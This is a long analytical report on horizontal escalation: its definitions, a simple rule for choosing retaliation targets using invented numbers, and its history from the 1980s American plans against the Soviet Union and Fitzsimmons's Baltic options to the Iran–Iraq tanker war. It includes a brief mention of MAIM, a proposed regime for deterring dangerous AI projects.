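# Horizontal escalation: retaliation against exposed targets in other regions and sectors

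## What horizontal escalation is and how a target is chosen

Horizontal escalation is the widening of a conflict to new places, states or economic sectors. It differs from vertical escalation, which raises the intensity of a conflict through more force, heavier weapons or more serious targets. A state under attack may escalate horizontally because it often cannot reach what its attacker values most, or does not dare to hit it. The attacker's capital, command posts and best factories tend to sit behind its strongest defenses, and hitting them could provoke a ruinous reply. The attacked state may instead strike the attacker's ships and garrisons abroad, or an oil plant in a country that lends the attacker its airfields. It may also disrupt a shipping lane or cut off the supply of a mineral that the attacker's industry cannot do without.

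Both sides attack in a long exchange, so this report uses fixed terms for them. The attacker is the state whose strike, sabotage or pressure provoked the retaliation, and the retaliator is the state that responds. A partner state is an ally of the attacker, or a host to its forces or firms, that did not carry out the attack itself. Counter-retaliation is anything the attacker and its partners then do in response to the retaliation. An exposed target is a place, ship, cable or supply that is weakly defended for its value, though very few are completely undefended.

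American planners considered horizontal escalation in the 1980s as a response to a Soviet attack, and Iran used it in the war that began in February 2026. It also matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to disable rivals' dangerous AI projects, because a government whose project was disabled would have to decide what to hit in return.

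### From Kahn's ladder to Pape's wider definition

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, established much of the vocabulary of escalation in his book *On Escalation* (1965). He defined escalation broadly as "an increase in the level of conflict in international crisis situations" (quoted in Davis and Stan, *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, 1984). He pictured it as a ladder, whose longest version had 44 rungs, from an ostensible crisis at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Davis and Stan, who were writing rules for computerized war games, found the ladder awkward because it ranks conflicts by violence alone and does not distinguish between theaters of war. They tracked geographic "spreading" separately and allowed it to substitute for or complement greater violence.

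Kahn distinguished "increasing intensity" from "widening the area" and named a third form "compounding escalation." *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND monograph by Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues (2008), reads the third form as a combination of the first two and defines its own terms along similar lines. Vertical escalation includes acts such as using a type of weapon that neither side has yet used in the conflict, or attacking a new category of target. Horizontal escalation expands the geographic scope of the conflict, for instance by operating in or through territory that the combatants had so far treated as neutral. Either kind of act counts as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, so one side can escalate without knowing it.

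Morgan and colleagues add a third, political dimension, which covers changes such as more extreme war aims or looser rules for protecting civilians. They warn against treating the three dimensions as mutually exclusive. The Doolittle Raid, the American air raid on Japan in 1942, was arguably both vertical and horizontal escalation. A blockade of the enemy's homeland during a limited regional war could be an escalation in all three dimensions.

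All of these definitions are about geography. The political scientist Robert Pape (2026), in *Why escalation favours Iran*, uses the term more broadly. For him, a state escalates horizontally when it widens the geographic and political scope of a conflict, which may draw in "additional states, economic sectors, and domestic publics". He thinks this especially suits the weaker side. A weaker state has little hope of beating a stronger one head-on, but it can multiply the places where the stronger one has something to lose.

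The wider definition is useful because it covers an export ban or a rise in insurance rates, which a map of the fighting would miss. But if every move that shakes opinion in the enemy's capital counts as horizontal escalation, the term excludes very little. One of Pape's historical cases is the offensive of January 1968, when North Vietnamese and Vietcong forces struck more than 100 cities and towns across South Vietnam. The offensive moved the war from the countryside into the cities, but within a country where it was already being fought, so it is a doubtful example on a strictly geographic definition. A retaliator can pick and strike new places, states and sectors, while domestic publics are a channel through which the harm reaches the leaders who decide.

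### Coercion and deterrence

A state that responds to an air campaign by hitting a tanker hopes to coerce the attacker, that is, to use harm or the threat of more to change what its government decides. The strike itself does very little militarily to stop the campaign. Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Horizontal Escalation*, calls the strategy's logic "principally coercive": it puts at risk interests that the conflict had not previously touched, so that the adversary reconsiders.

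Deterrence is the version of this that comes before the act. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs afterward, while deterrence by denial makes the attack look likely to fail. Fitzsimmons cites the British strategist Lawrence Freedman, who argues that denial is more reliable because, if the threat has to be carried out, denial takes the choice away from the adversary, while punishment lets the adversary decide how much more it will take. Horizontal escalation is nearly always punishment, so the retaliator can sink ships for months and the adversary can still decide to hold out.

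Both sides use deterrence. A state that expects to be attacked may threaten to strike shipping or partner states, hoping to prevent the attack. Once the attack has happened, the attacker tries to deter retaliation by defending the exposed targets or threatening a severe response. Morgan and colleagues also list reward or reassurance, which is easy to forget in wartime and makes restraint more attractive rather than making escalation less attractive.

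### Kinds of target and Epstein's four aims

Possible targets for retaliation differ mainly in who suffers the damage. The simplest are the attacker's own assets abroad, such as bases, warships and merchant ships under its flag, because striking them hurts the attacker without touching its homeland. Their distance from the homeland makes them fairly safe to strike, but it also tends to make them less important to the attacker. Fitzsimmons considers a case in which Russia has invaded a Baltic state and the United States responds by striking Russian forces in Syria. The bases there were within easy reach of cruise missiles and far enough from Russian soil that Moscow would have been unlikely to mistake the strikes for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces or leadership. But Russia had much less at stake in Syria than in a Baltic invasion, and Fitzsimmons doubts that losses there would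 have changed Moscow's mind.

A strike on a refinery or data center in a partner state hurts the original attacker only indirectly, to the extent that the partner's government puts pressure on the attacker, for example by closing a base or pushing for a ceasefire. Pape interprets Iran's strikes on Gulf states as an effort to make it politically harder for them to host American forces. But a partner may instead decide to enter the war against the retaliator.

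A retaliator can also target something that many states share, such as a strait or a cable route. A chokepoint is a narrow passage or a single supplier that a great deal of trade depends on and cannot easily bypass. According to Pape, about a fifth of the world's oil shipments pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and naval incidents or higher insurance costs can disrupt that traffic just as missiles can. Closing a strait has very wide effects that are hard to confine to the attacker. It also hurts the attacker's partners, neutral buyers and often the retaliator's own friends.

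The retaliator's aim also varies. In a 1983 article skeptical of the American plans of the time, Joshua Epstein set out four aims that horizontal escalation might serve, which Fitzsimmons summarizes. The first is punishment, in the sense just described. The second is taking hostages, which here means seizing something to trade back in a settlement. The third is seizing an asset or territory to keep as compensation for losses elsewhere. The fourth is striking to pin down or draw off the enemy's forces, or to distract its leaders.

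These aims call for different targets. A hostage has to survive, so the retaliator can use a captured tanker but not a burned-out data center. For compensation, the retaliator has to keep what it takes, which a weak state usually cannot do against a strong navy. Diversion can succeed even when the strikes fail, for example if a handful of drones that never hit anything force the attacker to send twenty warships on escort duty.

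### A rule of choice

For punishment, the commonest of the four, a simple rule captures most of the decision:

expected value = (1 − d) × V − R

Here d is the chance that the defenses stop the retaliation, V is the harm that the attacker's leaders feel if it succeeds, and R is the harm that the retaliator expects to suffer from counter-retaliation. Doing nothing has a value of zero, so the retaliator picks the target with the highest value, or does nothing if no target has a value above zero.

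V measures felt harm rather than dollars of damage, so a large loss may have a small V if nobody in power has to answer for it. Fitzsimmons makes this point about a possible blockade of Russian trade. The costs would mount over time, which is an advantage over a single strike, but they would spread thinly across the economy and population, and he expects them to carry less political force than sanctions aimed at members of the elite.

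The table uses invented numbers to describe a retaliator choosing among a data center in the attacker's homeland, a data center in a partner state, and a shipping lane.

| Target | V | d | R | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center in the attacker's homeland | 100 | 0.9 | 40 | −30 |
| Data center in a partner state | 30 | 0.3 | 8 | 13 |
| Shipping lane | 40 | 0.2 | 15 | 17 |
| Shipping lane with naval escorts | 40 | 0.5 | 15 | 5 |

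The homeland data center is by far the most valuable target on the list, but it ranks last because nine in ten attacks on it would fail, leaving an expected harm of only 10 against an expected cost of 40. The shipping lane ranks first, with a net value of 32 − 15 = 17. If the attacker now sends warships to escort the merchant vessels, and the chance of stopping an attack rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the lane's net value drops to 20 − 15 = 5. The retaliator then switches to the partner's data center, which still has a net value of 13.

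Each instrument of deterrence changes a different part of the rule. Denial raises d, and punishment raises R. To make the lane an unattractive target without escorts, the attacker would have to threaten a reply that harms the retaliator by more than 32. For the partner's data center, the harm would have to exceed 21. Reassurance changes neither d nor R but raises the value of doing nothing above zero. In the original example, before the escorts arrive, an offer worth more than 17 to the retaliator, such as a partial lifting of sanctions, would persuade it to hold back.

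The formula subtracts R in full whether or not the strike gets through, which assumes the attacker would answer a missile it shot down just as hard as one that landed. If counter-retaliation followed only successful strikes, the expression would be (1 − d) × (V − R), and the three targets would score 6, 15.4 and 20. The order stays the same, but an attempt on the homeland data center is now better than doing nothing. A government that wants to deter strikes on its homeland therefore has a reason to make clear that it will punish failed attempts too.

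### Guarding many sites with limited resources

The shift from the lane to the data center is an example of a problem that economists and political scientists studied closely after the attacks of September 2001. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models a government that must divide a fixed amount of protection among many sites while a terrorist group looks for the best one to hit. In horizontal escalation, the attacker and its partners are in the government's position, and the retaliator is in the terrorist group's.

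Mathews and Lowenberg (2012) describe the model in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's...*. For each site, the government has to weigh the loss from a successful attack, the probability that an attack would succeed, and the probability that the terrorists choose that site. More protection at one site makes an attack there less likely and less damaging on average, but it raises the expected loss at other sites by making attacks on them more likely. Powell solves the problem for any number of sites with a minimax procedure, which generally looks for the allocation that leaves the opponent's best option as poor as possible.

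With the invented numbers, minimax implies that spending on a single target soon stops helping. Raising d on the shipping lane from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers its value to 13, the same as the partner's data center. More escorts would not lower the retaliator's best payoff any further, because it could still get 13 by striking the data center. The attacker then has to strengthen both targets together. To make inaction the retaliator's better choice, it would need to raise d above 0.62 on the lane and above 0.73 at the data center, and then strengthen the next target as well.

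Powell's abstract describes a second option, which is to spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations that protect every site at once if they succeed. The wartime equivalent would be destroying the retaliator's missile launchers. This lowers the value of attacking any target on the list without diverting attacks from one target to another.

The order of moves also matters. In older models of this kind, called Blotto games, both players divide their forces at the same time. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, has the defender commit first, which seems to fit escorts and air-defense batteries better, since neither is easy to hide. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found that in such a setting the defender benefits from making its allocation public, because visible defenses steer the attack toward places where it will do less harm. In her model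 a site can even be "too secure": protecting it further shifts so much risk to a more valuable neighboring site that the defender would do better to leave the money unspent. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, let the defender randomize, so the attacker knows the odds that each asset is guarded but not which assets will be. A navy with fewer escorts than merchant ships to protect is in roughly that position.

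Mathews and Lowenberg cite evidence that displacement happens. Work by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler shows that terrorists moved from skyjackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors, and a later study found that better protection of government and military targets led to more attacks on businesses and private individuals. This evidence concerns small groups with few operatives. Bier assumes a single attack because it might exhaust the attacking group or expose it, but a state with hundreds of missiles doesn't need to choose only one target. If it can carry out both strikes, and they provoke no more counter-retaliation together than they would separately, it will hit the lane and the partner's data center for a total of 30. Escorts cut that total to 18, but they don't displace an attack onto the data center, because the state would have hit it anyway. Displacement between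 states should therefore be strongest where weapons are scarce, or where the retaliator fears that striking a second target would provoke a much larger response than striking the first.

### What the rule omits

The formula counts harm to a partner state only to the extent that the attacker's leaders feel it, which can be much less than the harm the partner suffers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the partner loses 80 if its data center is destroyed and 20 if the shipping lane is cut. Before the escorts arrive, the retaliator targets the lane, and the expected losses are 32 for the attacker and 16 for the partner. After they arrive, it targets the data center, so the attacker's expected loss falls by 11 to 21 and the partner's rises by 40 to 56.

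Research on separate defenders predicts this kind of friction. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* describes how one defender's heavy spending on security makes attackers with limited budgets more likely to target others. Mathews and Lowenberg describe a costly race between two governments that protect themselves independently, in which each has reason to spend more although both would be better off if neither did. Bier concludes that a single authority should allocate the defenses, but alliances rarely have one. A partner state that sees the escorts go elsewhere has good reason to ask for its own air defenses or to reconsider what it hosts.

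The calculation also leaves out the retaliator's own losses. A state that closes a strait may block its own exports. If the retaliator loses 10 in trade when an attack on the lane succeeds, the attack's expected value falls by 8, from 17 to 9, and the partner's data center becomes the better target even without escorts. Fitzsimmons judges a plan by its value and escalation risk, which correspond loosely to V and R, but also by its harm to other priorities, which the calculation omits. That harm includes forces drawn away from the main front, strained relations with allies, and losses in the operation itself.

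However, Solvang (2021), in *Escalation in asymmetrical relations*, summarizes an argument by Jan Angstrom and Magnus Petersson that a weak state may rationally escalate even with no prospect of winning, if doing so earns it a reputation for being hard to subdue and if submission would be worse in the long run than defeat. Such a state may find a strike with a negative score worth making, provided enough people see it.

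The most serious gap is that the retaliator does not know V. Epstein made this point about American planning. Choosing a target seemed to require knowing what the Kremlin valued, which was uncertain in peacetime and more uncertain in war, when values change. Suppose the 40 given for the shipping lane is really an average, and the harm felt would be either 10 or 70 with equal probability. The expected value is still 17, so a government that goes by averages will still choose the lane. Half the time it will get −7, when the partner's data center would have brought 13. A retaliator that knew the true figure in advance would pick the data center if the harm were 10 and the lane if it were 70, when the lane is worth 41. It would average 27. Good intelligence about the attacker's leaders is therefore worth 10 points in this example, more than half the value of the best strike available without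 it.

The attacker has the same difficulty in reverse, since it has to guess what the retaliator believes about V before it can tell which targets need guarding. Powell and Bier both treat the case of a defender unsure of the other side's preferences. In Bier's version, it may still be best to leave a low-value site unprotected, though people living nearby would find this harder to accept than planners in the capital would.

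## American plans of the 1980s to answer a Soviet attack in other regions

When the United States took up horizontal escalation in 1980, it led the stronger of the two Cold War alliances but was weak in the Persian Gulf. The Iranian revolution had overthrown a friendly government there in 1979, and that December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, on Iran's eastern border. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would repel any outside attempt to control the Gulf region, by force if necessary. His officials then had to work out what they would do if the Soviet army invaded Iran. In that war, the United States would have been retaliating for a Soviet attack on a third country, one that was holding American diplomats hostage.

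### From a White House meeting to a presidential directive

At the start of 1980, *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* described three options for answering a Soviet attack in the Gulf region. Odom called none of them very attractive, and none involved striking Soviet interests elsewhere. Washington could escalate quickly to the nuclear level and then bargain its way back down, as it had in the crises of 1962 and 1973, but Odom thought the Soviet nuclear buildup had ruled that out. It could also send troops to the Saudi side of the Gulf and try to contain the war within the region, or leave the ground fighting to local armies and begin a long rearmament at home.

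At a meeting on August 22, Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted that the United States could not defend Iran. He said that after 30 days, one and one-third American divisions would face 16 to 20 Soviet ones, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. The history excerpted in Bunk's *The Forgotten World War III Scare of 1980* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed they could not hold Iran "on any line." Officials weighed whether to spread the war to other regions or use nuclear weapons.

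Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told colleagues on September 2 that the United States had no meaningful capability for vertical escalation and therefore had to develop one for horizontal escalation. Ames, in *Memorandum From the National Intelligence Officer for Near East and South Asia*, recorded Brzezinski as saying that the United States could close the Black and Baltic seas, blockade the ports of Murmansk and Vladivostok, challenge the Soviet fleet at sea, and impose "proxy penalties" in South Yemen, Cuba, Ethiopia, Libya and Angola. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie replied that this all sounded like World War III, and that the Europeans did not see the crisis that way. Ames also noted that the Soviet Union had no external weakness comparable to the West's in the Persian Gulf, which would be a problem for every later version of the plan.

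Muskie also worried about bluffing. At the next meeting, the officials argued over a message to Moscow. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, he resisted an explicit promise to fight over Iran because the United States lacked the forces to win there. Brown and Brzezinski answered that the United States could not have defended Berlin either, yet had deterred an attack by leaving no doubt that it would respond. Brown suggested arming the Chinese, but Brzezinski doubted that China would fight the Soviets if the Americans would not. The officials settled on a warning that a Soviet attack on Iran "could lead to a direct military confrontation." Later that month, Muskie read it aloud to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who dismissed it as piling "word upon word."

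The Pentagon finished its own study of the idea in October. In this top-secret paper, which Fitzsimmons describes, the staff assessed ten options, including supporting insurgents in Soviet client states, striking Cuba and blockading Soviet trade by sea. They reasoned that a useful option had to change the Soviet calculation of gains and losses, win bargaining chips for a settlement, or force Moscow to divert troops from its main attack. They weighed any such benefit against the chance of a Soviet counterattack in kind and a higher risk of general war.

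When the staff applied these tests, it found no response that would clearly harm the Soviets as much as taking Iran would benefit them. Only a major escalation could do that much harm, and it would carry a heavy risk of a worldwide war between NATO and the Soviet bloc, which could then turn nuclear.

Officials disagreed about horizontal escalation, largely because they assumed different alternatives. Some thought Iran could not be defended directly and considered horizontal escalation risky but acceptable, since the other choices were to give up the country or use nuclear weapons. Others saw it as a supplement to a direct defense and were more skeptical. Walter Slocombe, a senior policy official, wrote to Brown that feasible options such as striking Cuba were too small to affect Soviet capabilities or incentives in Iran. The options that would have mattered, such as a Chinese attack on the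 Soviet Union, were not feasible enough to rely on.

Fitzsimmons writes that this ambivalence, together with Carter's election defeat, deferred further planning. But the idea had already entered policy in a loose form. In *Presidential Directive/NSC–63*, Carter committed the government in January 1981 to developing military options "in and outside the region" to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces near the Gulf.

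### The Reagan years

Ronald Reagan's advisers took the idea further and often spoke of "counteroffensives." In its 1982 report to Congress, the Defense Department said deterrence depended partly on "the prospect that we might carry the war to other arenas." Administration officials argued that if the Soviets attacked in the Persian Gulf, the United States should be able to hit back there or in Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or the Asian part of the Soviet Union.

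The idea probably influenced the navy most. The Maritime Strategy, the navy's plan for its part in a global conventional war, called for fleets that could attack Soviet ships and land targets around the world at the same time, wherever the war had started. This was one of several arguments for the decade's large naval buildup.

Reagan's officials stopped talking about horizontal escalation after the administration's first few years, though none publicly renounced it. The Soviet attack that would have tested it never came. Fitzsimmons says that references to the strategy never reappeared. That may be true of official statements, but according to *Imperatives of the Pacific Frontier*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, officers in the late 1980s still maintained that the ability to open a front in the Pacific could help deter or defeat a Soviet attack in Europe.

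### The objections of Epstein and RAND

In a 1983 article, Joshua Epstein judged the strategy neither clear nor credible. Much like Slocombe in his memo, he concluded that the targets the United States could most easily hit would have little coercive value, and that attacking the ones Moscow valued most would carry the highest risk of further escalation. He also doubted that planners could tell what the Kremlin valued, which would leave them unsure which targets fell into which group. Epstein warned that distant operations would draw scarce forces away from the main fight, a danger acknowledged in Reagan's classified 1982 National Security Strategy.

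The Pentagon's policy office sponsored a longer study at RAND, *Second-Area Operations*. Perry, Lorell and Lewis (1984) preferred that term to "horizontal escalation" because fighting in a second place need not raise the level of violence. They meant a state's use of force where it is locally superior, to worsen its opponent's position worldwide, when it cannot act in the main theater or could do so only with unacceptable consequences.

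They then reviewed several centuries of wars to see how such operations had turned out. Operations meant to win a war or decide a central confrontation had a poor record. Even the nominal successes, such as the Allied invasion of Italy in 1943, rarely had the intended long-term effects, and planners chronically underestimated the forces they would need. Brief operations with modest local aims did better but usually achieved the least.

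Several of the study's cases show the danger of weakening the main front. In 1941 Britain moved troops from North Africa to Greece and was defeated in both places. Germany and Italy regained control of Libya, which by the study's estimate delayed the Allied occupation of the North African coast by two years. A diversion can also succeed, as in August 1914, when Germany sent two army corps from France to East Prussia to meet a Russian advance. Their absence contributed to the German defeat on the Marne.

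Other cases show how hard it is to predict the enemy's response. When the United States began bombing Japan from airfields in China, Japanese forces expanded their zone of occupation there, easily beat a larger Chinese Nationalist army and left the Nationalist government weaker than before. The Doolittle Raid of 1942, which risked a handful of bombers mostly for morale, turned out far better for the Americans. Japan's leaders responded by trying to extend their planned defensive perimeter toward Hawaii, and lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in the attempt. Perry and colleagues doubt that anyone in Washington had wanted to provoke a major naval attack on an outnumbered American fleet. If the United States had lost the battle, the raid would be a standard example of a small strike that provoked a disastrous response.

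The retaliator also has to make its own moves distinguishable from those of other states. If Israel had struck Syria during an American confrontation with Moscow, Soviet leaders might have thought the strike was part of an American plan. If Cuba had attacked the American base at Guantánamo, Washington would have had to work out whether the attack was part of a Soviet plan.

Perry and colleagues saw some value in the strategy, because they thought the ability to carry out such operations could itself deter an opponent. But they gave priority to forces that could respond quickly to Soviet operations of this kind, since those forces could also start modest operations of their own.

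### Fitzsimmons's four options in a Baltic war

In 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fitzsimmons returned to the question for a similar situation. Most analysts expected that Russia could quickly seize territory in the Baltic states. NATO would then have to choose between a counterattack likely to bring heavy losses and trying to negotiate a Russian withdrawal while in a weak position. Fitzsimmons asked whether NATO could instead put pressure on Russia elsewhere, and he compared four options on his three criteria.

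| Option | Potential value | Escalation risk | Cost to other priorities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike Russian forces in Syria | Low; Russia had little at stake there | Modest | Low; mainly munitions | Feasible, but too small to coerce |
| Intercept Russian ships and trade | Moderate, but slow to take effect | Manageable | High; many ships and much allied help | Some deterrent value, but unlikely to reverse an invasion |
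| Strike bases in Russia's Far East | Painful losses, but ones Moscow probably expected | Significant; higher if NATO had not yet struck Russian soil | High; scarce cruise missiles and probably carriers | Unlikely to be decisive |
| Seize Crimea | Highest | Highest, including nuclear use | Highest; comparable to a Baltic counterattack | Best chance of changing Moscow's mind, and the most dangerous |

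Russia's leaders could identify their own exposed targets as well as NATO could. By the time they ordered an invasion, they would probably have accepted the loss of any ships and distant bases they could not protect. Fighting in the Baltic region would also probably cause much of the disruption that a blockade was meant to cause, even if NATO intercepted no ships. Baltic ports handled more than half of Russia's container trade and more than a third of its seaborne crude oil exports. The remaining trade would be harder to stop. A blockade of Vladivostok, for instance, would depend on Japan and South Korea, which might not want to invite Russian retaliation over a distant war.

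The risk of striking the Far East bases depends heavily on timing. If NATO were already hitting Russian territory near the Baltic, the new strikes would be a small further escalation, but if they were the first attacks on Russian soil, they could prompt a limited nuclear strike. The region also has nuclear-armed submarines and long-range bombers, so Moscow might mistake a raid on ordinary bases for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Fitzsimmons suggests keeping the B-2 bomber out of the operation because it can carry nuclear weapons.

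Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014, is the only one of the four options that Fitzsimmons thought might cause Russia to move substantial forces away from the Baltic. It mattered to Moscow about as much as a Baltic conquest would, and Russian planners might have thought an attack there unlikely because it would be so difficult. But for the same reasons it was the option most likely to provoke a severe response. It would also have needed support from Turkey and other Black Sea states. The attack was supposed to make a Baltic counterattack unnecessary, but it might have used up the forces needed for one.

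Fitzsimmons concludes that the drawbacks of horizontal escalation would usually outweigh its benefits, but he sees two limited roles for it. Before a war, Russian leaders might share his doubts about all four options and still not be confident that NATO would reject them, so letting Moscow see some planning could add to deterrence at little expense. After a successful invasion, a strike elsewhere could show that NATO was willing to take losses, which would make its threat of a counterattack more believable. The pressure would come mainly from that threat, so a state that could not threaten a counterattack would gain much less from such a strike.

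### The Goldilocks Challenge

RAND researchers later called this dilemma the "Goldilocks Challenge." According to a summary of their report that the security news site OODA Loop reproduced, it affects strategies that rely on inflicting losses, such as a distant blockade or a punitive air campaign. Planners have to identify, with high confidence, targets valuable enough to influence the enemy's decisions but not so valuable that hitting them brings unacceptable retaliation.

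*Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024) calls the choice of targets the most influential factor under American control for managing escalation in such a war. It recommends building a strong capability for denial that would still work if the president allowed only limited strikes on the Chinese mainland, or none.

The challenge adds two limits to the simple rule for choosing a target, (1 − d) × V − R, which counts any harm to the attacker's leaders as a gain. To coerce them, the harm V has to exceed what they expect to gain by carrying on, while the counter-retaliation R has to stay below what the retaliator can bear. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving defenses aside, that the attacker will stop only if the harm exceeds 70, and that the retaliator can bear no more than 50. It has three possible targets:

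| Target | V | R |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison abroad | 20 | 5 |
| Merchant shipping | 40 | 15 |
| Disputed territory | 90 | 80 |

Hitting both the garrison and the shipping would cause harm of only 60, which is not enough to stop the attacker. Hitting the territory would stop the attacker, but the counter-retaliation would be too severe. No target or combination satisfies both limits, which is roughly the position Slocombe described in 1980.

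### Whether the objections apply to a weaker state

For a state under heavy attack, the same table can lead to a different conclusion. R should include only the harm that retaliation adds. If the attacker's bombing would inflict 60 of the 80 points anyway, striking the territory adds only 20, which the retaliator can bear. The attacker's stake may also be smaller. Moscow would have invaded Iran or the Baltic states for a major prize and accepted heavy losses in advance, but a strong state sometimes attacks a weak one for a limited purpose. If continuing the attack is worth only 30 points to its leaders, the harm from lost shipping is enough to stop them.

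The claim that attacking easy targets does not coerce an opponent was partly a judgment about the Soviet Union and Russia. Ames noted that the Soviet Union had no equivalent to the Persian Gulf, and Fitzsimmons points out that Russia depends less on seaborne trade than China or the United States does. A power with bases, partners and trade routes all over the world gives a retaliator more targets to choose from.

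A state that can accomplish little on the main front also loses less by diverting forces from it. Perry and colleagues observe that operations in a second area look most attractive when a state has few good uses for its spare forces in the main theater. A short-range missile that cannot reach the attacker's homeland may still reach a port in a partner state. A retaliator acting alone also needs no permission from allies, whereas Muskie had to consider the Europeans and most of Fitzsimmons's options depended on other governments.

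A weaker state is therefore in much the same position as the officials of 1980 who thought Iran indefensible and were willing to take the risk. But a lack of alternatives makes horizontal escalation more appealing, not more effective. Perry and colleagues warn that a state in an unfavorable position must be especially careful not to make a bad situation worse. The attacker's leaders may have allowed for the obvious forms of retaliation before they attacked. The discount on R also disappears if the attacker has been holding back, because a government whose power stations, oil exports or own survival have not yet come under attack still has a great deal to lose.

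Widening a war can also bring in new enemies. In early 1917 Germany, stalemated on the Western Front, resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, which exposed neutral merchant ships to attack without warning. Its leaders judged that this probably would not bring the United States into the war, and that if it did, American troops would arrive too late to prevent a German victory. The United States declared war in April, and its troops arrived in time to help defeat Germany the following year.

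## Attacks on tankers and tanker seizures in the Gulf, 1984 to 2024

Seventy years after Germany's submarine campaign drew the United States into the First World War, Iran's attacks on neutral merchant ships drew American forces into its war with Iraq, though on a far smaller scale. Saddam Hussein's army had invaded Iran in September 1980, and by 1984 neither side could win on land. Both then attacked ships in the Persian Gulf, in what became known as the tanker war. From 2019 on, Iran again responded to pressure by targeting ships, but it relied more on seizing them than on damaging them.

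### Why Iran had no Iraqi tankers to attack

Iraq began the attacks on shipping because it was at a disadvantage on land. Armacost (1987), an under secretary of state, explained in his Senate testimony, *U.S. Policy in the Persian Gulf and Kuwaiti Reflagging*, that Iran had three times Iraq's population and a great advantage in a long land war. Iraq hoped to regain momentum at sea and to cut the oil revenue that paid for Iran's war effort. *Deterrence Without Escalation* (Mobley, 2022), a study of hundreds of declassified American and British documents, found that Iraq also wanted to keep the world's attention on the Gulf. Iran preferred to confine the war to land, so its own attacks on shipping answered one act of horizontal escalation with another.

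Iran's simplest reply would have been to attack Iraqi tankers, but there were none in the Gulf because Iran had destroyed Iraq's oil terminal early in the war. Iran had also persuaded Syria to shut Iraq's pipeline to the Mediterranean. Iraq then built up new export routes through Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and by 1987 it was exporting 1.5 million barrels a day by land.

Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which supported Iraq's war effort, were easier for Iran to reach. Kuwait also let Iraqi cargo through its port. Neither country took part in Iraq's attacks, which makes them partner states, but little separated them from co-belligerents. Saudi Arabia shot down an Iranian jet over its territorial waters in 1984, according to Country Studies' *The Tanker War, 1984-87*, and Mobley notes that Iran saw Kuwait as close to a co-belligerent. Attacks on ships trading with the two countries could reduce Iraq's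 supplies and might frighten their governments into abandoning Iraq.

From 1981 to 1983 Iraq attacked 43 ships at the northern end of the Gulf, and Iran did not respond in kind. In March 1984 Iraq extended its attacks to ships serving Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and Iran began its own attacks on shipping two months later. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988) gives the count that American publications used most widely.

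| Year | Attacks by Iraq | Attacks by Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 53 | 18 |
| 1985 | 33 | 14 |
| 1986 | 66 | 45 |
| 1987 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 240 | 168 |

The earlier attacks bring Iraq's total to 283. Other counts differ considerably. The United Nations listed 340 ships for these four years instead of 408, while the American Society of International Law cites about 550 attacks, more than a third of them by Iran.

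Iraqi pilots mostly fired French Exocet missiles at any large radar contact near the Iranian coast, often without identifying it. Iran usually identified its targets carefully, since many ships in the Gulf were serving its own ports. It also had weaker weapons. Cox (2018), in *No Higher Honor*, a U.S. Navy history, describes speedboats firing rocket-propelled grenades and helicopters firing anti-tank missiles, neither of which did much harm to a large tanker. One Iranian frigate, the *Sabalan*, became notorious for firing into ships' crew quarters. By the United Nations' count, the two sides' attacks on shipping killed at least 116 people between 1984 and 1987.

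### A small effect on oil and a large one on Kuwait

Commercial shipping in the Gulf at first fell by a quarter and the price of crude oil rose sharply, according to the Strauss Center's *Strait of Hormuz*, a University of Texas study. Neither effect lasted. Even at its most intense, the campaign disrupted no more than 2 percent of the ships passing through the Gulf. Armacost put the share at less than 1 percent in 1987 and told the senators that "the world learned to live with the tanker war." Producers outside the Gulf had plenty of oil to sell, and the Arab states were sending more of theirs by pipeline.

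Tankers also proved hard to sink. Of the 239 tankers hit, 55 (23 percent) sank or were damaged beyond repair, compared with 39 percent of bulk carriers and 34 percent of freighters. Newspapers compared tonnage figures with Second World War losses, but many of those figures came from huge ships with minor damage.

Insurance rates rose and fell with the attacks. The Strauss Center reports that in May 1984, after a strike on a Saudi tanker, insurers charged 7.5 percent of a ship's value to cover its hull on a voyage to Kharg. Rates halved in January 1985 and doubled again that spring. Insurers faced about $2 billion in claims by the end of the war, but premiums never kept shipowners out of the Gulf for long, because a tanker's cargo was worth so much. The Strauss Center calculates that a 2 percent premium on a $100 million tanker carrying two million barrels adds only $1 to the price of each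 barrel. A 7.5 percent premium would add $3.75. Iran cut its prices to compensate buyers for the extra cost.

Iraq's attacks nevertheless halved Iran's exports, according to Country Studies, while Iran's retaliation did no comparable damage to Iraqi oil exports. Iran threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz but held back until 2026 because its own oil had to pass through it.

The retaliation hurt Kuwait much more than it hurt Iraq or the oil market. In September 1986 Iran began to single out ships bound to or from Kuwait, and groups it inspired stepped up sabotage inside the country. By one count, attacks on ships using Kuwaiti ports rose from 10 in 1986 to 40 in 1987. Iran said openly that it wanted Kuwait to stop financing Iraq and unloading Iraq's goods.

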